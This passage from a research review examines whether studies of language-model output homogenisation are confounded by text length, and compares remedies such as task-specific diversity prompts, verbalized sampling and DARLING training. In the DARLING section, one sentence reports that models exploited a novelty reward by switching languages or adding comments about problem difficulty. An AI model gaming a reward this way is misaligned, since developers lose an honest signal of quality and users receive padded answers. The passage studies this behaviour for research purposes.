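Centring also does not fix the length problem. After centring and renormalising, DeBERTa similarity in the truncation test was 0.34 at 10 words, 0.03 at 40 and 0.32 at 150. Very short comments still look similar to each other, as do very long ones, because each group lies in its own region away from the average.

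### Which other studies are exposed

Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that measured homogenisation or diversity with embeddings. They rated how exposed each study was to the length problem, based on its embedding model, its design and its treatment of length.

| Design | Studies | Medium or higher exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison at one time | 19 | 4 |
| Comparison over time | 12 | 6 |

The studies exposed to length effects include Corpus and colleagues' petition study and Patel and colleagues' comparison of successive AI models, which found that different companies' models had grown more alike. Liu and Shu could not verify that any of the 12 comparisons over time adjusted its similarity scores for length, and only Burtch's centred its embeddings. The exposure ratings are Liu and Shu's own judgement, and a high rating means that length could have affected a result, not that it did.

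The direction of the change in petition length raises concern about bias, but the size of any bias is unknown. Comparing only petitions of similar length would not fully resolve this. The tool makes petitions longer, so the short ones written after its launch probably include fewer AI drafts. Another useful check would be to compare only the first 100 words of each petition, excluding petitions shorter than that.

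Liu and Shu recommend several checks for anyone reporting a trend in embedding similarity:

- Report how similar two random texts are. If they already score above 0.9, little room remains for differences in meaning.
- Use an embedding model trained to compare texts, and repeat the analysis with several models and several starting dates.
- Compare texts of similar length, and publish the result of the length-only placebo beside the main estimate. The placebo reuses existing embeddings, so it costs almost nothing.
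- Prefer distances that don't require renormalising. If centred and uncentred results point in opposite directions, report both and find out why.
- Separate shared topics from shared style. Comments on Reddit became more alike for several weeks around major political events, and the largest jump in r/AskALiberal came in the week of the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023.
- Run the analysis on artificial data with no effect. In simulations of the Reddit design without any change in length, 10 to 15 percent of runs gave a "significant" result, when only 5 percent should have.

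These checks would have caught the Reddit error, but Liu and Shu developed them after finding it and have tested them on only two platforms and one experiment.

### Whether the complexity measures share the weakness

Juzek's word counts do not use embeddings and are relative to total text length, so longer articles would not inflate them. Sourati and colleagues also measured variety without embeddings, so the fault in the Reddit study cannot explain their results. But several of their complexity measures depend on length in another way. A longer text repeats more words, which lowers its ratio of distinct words to all words, and it usually contains more words that occur only once.

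Their study tracks how much these scores differ between texts, so the measured variation would fall if text lengths became more uniform, even if writing style stayed the same. Suppose writers use 120 distinct words in a 200-word story and 400 in a 1,000-word story, for ratios of 0.6 and 0.4. An even mix of the two lengths gives varied ratios, but if everyone later writes 500-word stories in the same style, the variation disappears.

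Something similar happened in the Reddit data. Liu originally reported that differences in word entropy, a measure of vocabulary similar to one that Sourati and colleagues used, shrank twice as much among conservatives as among progressives. In the reanalysis, Liu attributes the shrinkage to comment lengths becoming less varied. Among comments of similar length, the two groups no longer differed.

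Sourati and colleagues excluded Reddit stories under 200 words but describe no other adjustment for length, so the trends in their time series could partly reflect more uniform text lengths. The rewriting experiment has the same weakness. The models did cause the fall in variance there, but they could have done so partly by making texts more equal in length instead of more alike in style. Corpus and colleagues avoided most of this problem by averaging the distinct-word ratio over windows of 50 words. Applying their measure to the Reddit, Patch and arXiv texts would show how much of the decline in vocabulary differences remains.

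## Attempts to restore variety

A good remedy for homogenisation would make a model's stories more varied without changing its answer to an arithmetic problem each time. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort requests into eight kinds, according to what should differ between two answers to the same request.

| Kind of request | Example | What should vary |
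|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The result |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method |
| Open problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Encyclopaedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
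| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Creative elements, such as plot or genre |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint |

The boundaries are not always clear. The example meant to have one correct answer has two, because among Spanish-speaking countries Mexico has the most people and Argentina the most land.

In a check of the categories, 22 people judged whether pairs of GPT-4o's answers were meaningfully different. Only half of them saw the taxonomy's criterion for each request, and the two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. Language models that applied the taxonomy matched the group that had not seen the criteria almost as well or better (0.90 to 0.94). Embedding distance did worse (0.78), as did the classifier (0.60) behind NoveltyBench, a test of variety on open-ended requests. The comparison used only 105 pairs of answers and left out maths problems.

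Jain and colleagues propose a two-step remedy. The model first classifies the request, then follows an instruction to vary the aspects of the answer that should differ for that kind of request. These are tone, genre, point of view, theme and structure for a story, and the method but not the answer for a maths problem. They compared this remedy with general requests for different or diverse answers, using 344 prompts and five models.

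On questions with one correct answer, the general instructions produced about two different answers in five attempts, so at least one was wrong. With the task-specific instructions, the three commercial models gave only one answer. On maths problems, only the task-specific instructions produced different methods, usually two or three. In all five models, the task-specific instructions also produced more variety than the general ones on stories, advice and other open requests.

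The measure probably favours this remedy, because the judges looked for the same differences that the model was told to produce. A model told to vary genre could score well by telling one plot as a comedy and then as a thriller. Jain and colleagues also measured repetition only within each model. If every company's model suggested the same five Mother's Day gifts, each would still look varied by itself.

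A company could apply both steps automatically, but it would still have to choose which answer to show. Always showing the highest-rated one might bring back the model's usual answer, so the choice would have to be partly random.

### Five ways to reword a request

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared many language models on the same open-ended questions. It concluded that developers must change how they train models, after finding that min-p, a sampling rule meant to increase variety, left most of the similarity in place. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the failure of one sampling rule says nothing about prompts. They asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, collecting 50 answers per model and topic for a plain request and for each of five rewordings:

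- a request for a "creative" metaphor
- a request for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés
- a request to draw on an unexpected domain, with a "bonus" for creativity
- an instruction to write as a poet known for startling images
- an instruction to consider what most language models would write, then do something else

All five rewordings increased the variety of the embeddings. Effective rank, one measure of this variety, estimates how many independent directions the answers spread over. The poet instruction raised it from 17.4 to 28.9 within the average model, and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all the models' answers combined. The models' average answers moved apart much less, and by one measure not at all.

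Answer length does not easily explain these gains. The poet instruction produced the shortest answers, but variety also rose with rewordings that made answers longer.

Schaeffer and colleagues counted ideas by having a language model assign each answer to one core idea. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers the model could classify fell from 0.48 to about 0.34, but the share of all answers it could not classify rose from 0.20 to between 0.39 and 0.45. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet instruction and to 3.97 with the instruction to avoid the usual metaphor, but neither increase was significant.

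This is weak evidence that the number of ideas stayed the same, because a result is significant only if at least ten of the 12 topics change in the same direction. The unclassifiable answers could also contain new ideas or confused ones, and the study did not assess quality. The rewordings clearly made the favourite idea less dominant, but they may or may not have added others.

Users can add such phrases themselves. A company can also put them in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, so that every user would benefit without having to add them.

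### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a prompt that changes the form of the request. It works as follows:

1. The prompt asks for five answers and an estimated probability for each. It can also ask for unusual answers by requiring every probability to be below 0.10.
2. The model writes all five in one reply.
3. The user reads all five, or software picks one at random, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

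Models are poor at choosing randomly, so software should make the final choice. In one example from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model produced the digit 3 in 94.5 percent of 200 runs. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes another remedy, which uses random strings to supply the randomness.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model asked for one joke gives its most likely joke, while a model asked for several jokes with probabilities gives its most likely distribution of jokes. That distribution can resemble the one in the pretraining text. When asked directly for a US state, models kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for states with probabilities, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text. The method may therefore also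 restore that text's biases, and a country that people rarely write about in English would still rarely appear in the outputs.

Verbalized sampling can change ideas as well as wording. When asked directly for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three times about a woman named Elara who vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, its stories were about a friend's email announcing a move to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses during a set.

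People rated the variety of pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities as well seems to matter more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did no better, and sometimes worse, than asking for a list of all possible answers. That test included simple questions with many valid answers, which are more like naming a tree than writing a poem.

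The gains in variety were 1.5 to 2 times as large in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as in their smaller versions. The basic prompt somewhat reduced quality, as judged by another model, but the reduction was smaller in the larger models. A company could use the method without users noticing, though it would have to generate five answers to show one.

### How much a prompt can recover

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference, when the model is answering requests, cannot restore variety on their own. But the only such change they tested was making reasoning models answer directly. They did not reword requests, so their experiment does not contradict the gains Schaeffer and colleagues found.

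If training has settled a model's preferences, that would explain why the plain request keeps producing the same favourite and why turning off reasoning rarely helps. But a few extra words can make the favourite less dominant, which fits the view that less common answers remain available. The unclear result for the number of ideas fits either view.

In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, verbalized sampling recovered some of the variety that a model had lost in training. They had the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 continue poems after each stage of training, and measured variety as the average cosine distance between its answers, in percent. The base model scored 45.4. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 10.8 after preference tuning. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 throughout.

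Preference tuning therefore halved the variety of direct answers but hardly changed the variety the better prompt could produce. The prompt recovered only a little over a third of the variety lost at SFT. It did not recover about a third of the base model's variety, although some of that may have been incoherent text. For this model and task, Karouzos and colleagues are right that a prompt does not restore everything, but it restores enough that training is not the only remedy worth trying.

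### Rewarding variety in training

Training could make variety the default. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced a method called DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning). For each request, the model writes eight answers. A reward model scores their quality, and a classifier trained on human judgements groups answers that mean the same thing. Each answer's diversity score is

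(*G* − *g*)/(*G* − 1),

where *G* is the number of answers and *g* is the size of the answer's group, in the notation of *Creative Priming* (2026). The method multiplies this score by the quality score. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming. Two use the same pun on "bug" and the other two are different. The bug jokes each have a diversity score of 2/3, and the others score 1. If the bug jokes have a quality of 0.9 and the others 0.7, training on quality alone would favour the bug jokes. DARLING multiplies quality by diversity, so the bug jokes' reward falls to 0.6 while the others' stays at 0.7, and training favours the others. If the others had a quality of only 0.5, the bug jokes would still earn the higher reward. Multiplying the scores prevents a bad answer from earning a high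 reward just for being unusual.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models that had already gone through post-training. The table shows the average number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench.

| Model | Before | Trained on quality only | Trained with DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 2.95 | 2.31 | 4.26 |

DARLING mostly prevented a further loss of variety in the smaller model and increased variety by 44 percent in the larger one. Quality did not fall. On AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4o to compare answers, DARLING's win rates were 55 and 80 percent, compared with 49 and 73 percent for training on quality alone.

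The method produces more varied ideas than a reward for unusual wording does. When Li and colleagues rewarded word sequences that appeared in no other answer, the smaller model gave only 3.59 distinct answers. On maths problems, models often exploited that reward by switching languages or adding comments about how hard the problem was.

NoveltyBench is a favourable test for DARLING because their classifiers were trained on the same human judgements. Jain and colleagues found that NoveltyBench's classifier also matched human judgements less closely than embeddings did. In preliminary experiments, they replaced DARLING's classifier with judges that apply their taxonomy. This increased variety further on tasks that call for it and let training discourage variety on questions with one correct answer.

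Users of a model trained this way don't need to do anything. When asked four times for one shop to try first for a leather wallet, the original 70-billion-parameter Llama answered "Amazon" every time. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but it also gave long explanations, although the user had asked for only one suggestion. Only developers, or people who can retrain an open model, can use this method. Li and colleagues did not test whether it makes different companies' models less alike.

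### Shared and personal assistants

Another option is to give people different assistants. The mathematical model of writing style by Thejaswi and colleagues compares three arrangements:

- Everyone uses the same assistant, and its style never changes.
- Everyone uses the same assistant, which keeps learning from the average of all users' writing.
- Each writer has a personal assistant. A share ρ of what it learns comes from that writer's text, and the rest comes from everyone's.

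If all writers conform to the same degree, λ, both shared assistants eventually shrink the difference between any two writers' styles to 1 − λ times the difference between their preferred styles. Learning from users moves the common style closer to theirs, but doesn't make the writers' styles more different from each other. With personal assistants, the factor is (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ).

At two-thirds conformity, a shared assistant leaves one-third of each difference. Variety in the model depends on the square of the differences, so only one-ninth of it survives. Personal assistants preserve a quarter of the variety if they take half of what they learn from their own user, and all of it if they learn only from their own user. If they learn only from the whole population, they preserve no more than a shared assistant does.

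These results depend on writers having a preferred style that the assistant doesn't change. A student who learns to write with an assistant might come to prefer its style, and a personal assistant would then reinforce that preference. The model also leaves out other influences, such as books and colleagues.

Personalisation could work without effort from users if a company updated each assistant automatically. It would do little for new users or for people who accept every draft unchanged, because the assistant would have nothing of their own to learn from. The model also describes only style, so two people with personal assistants could each get a story in their own voice but with the same plot.
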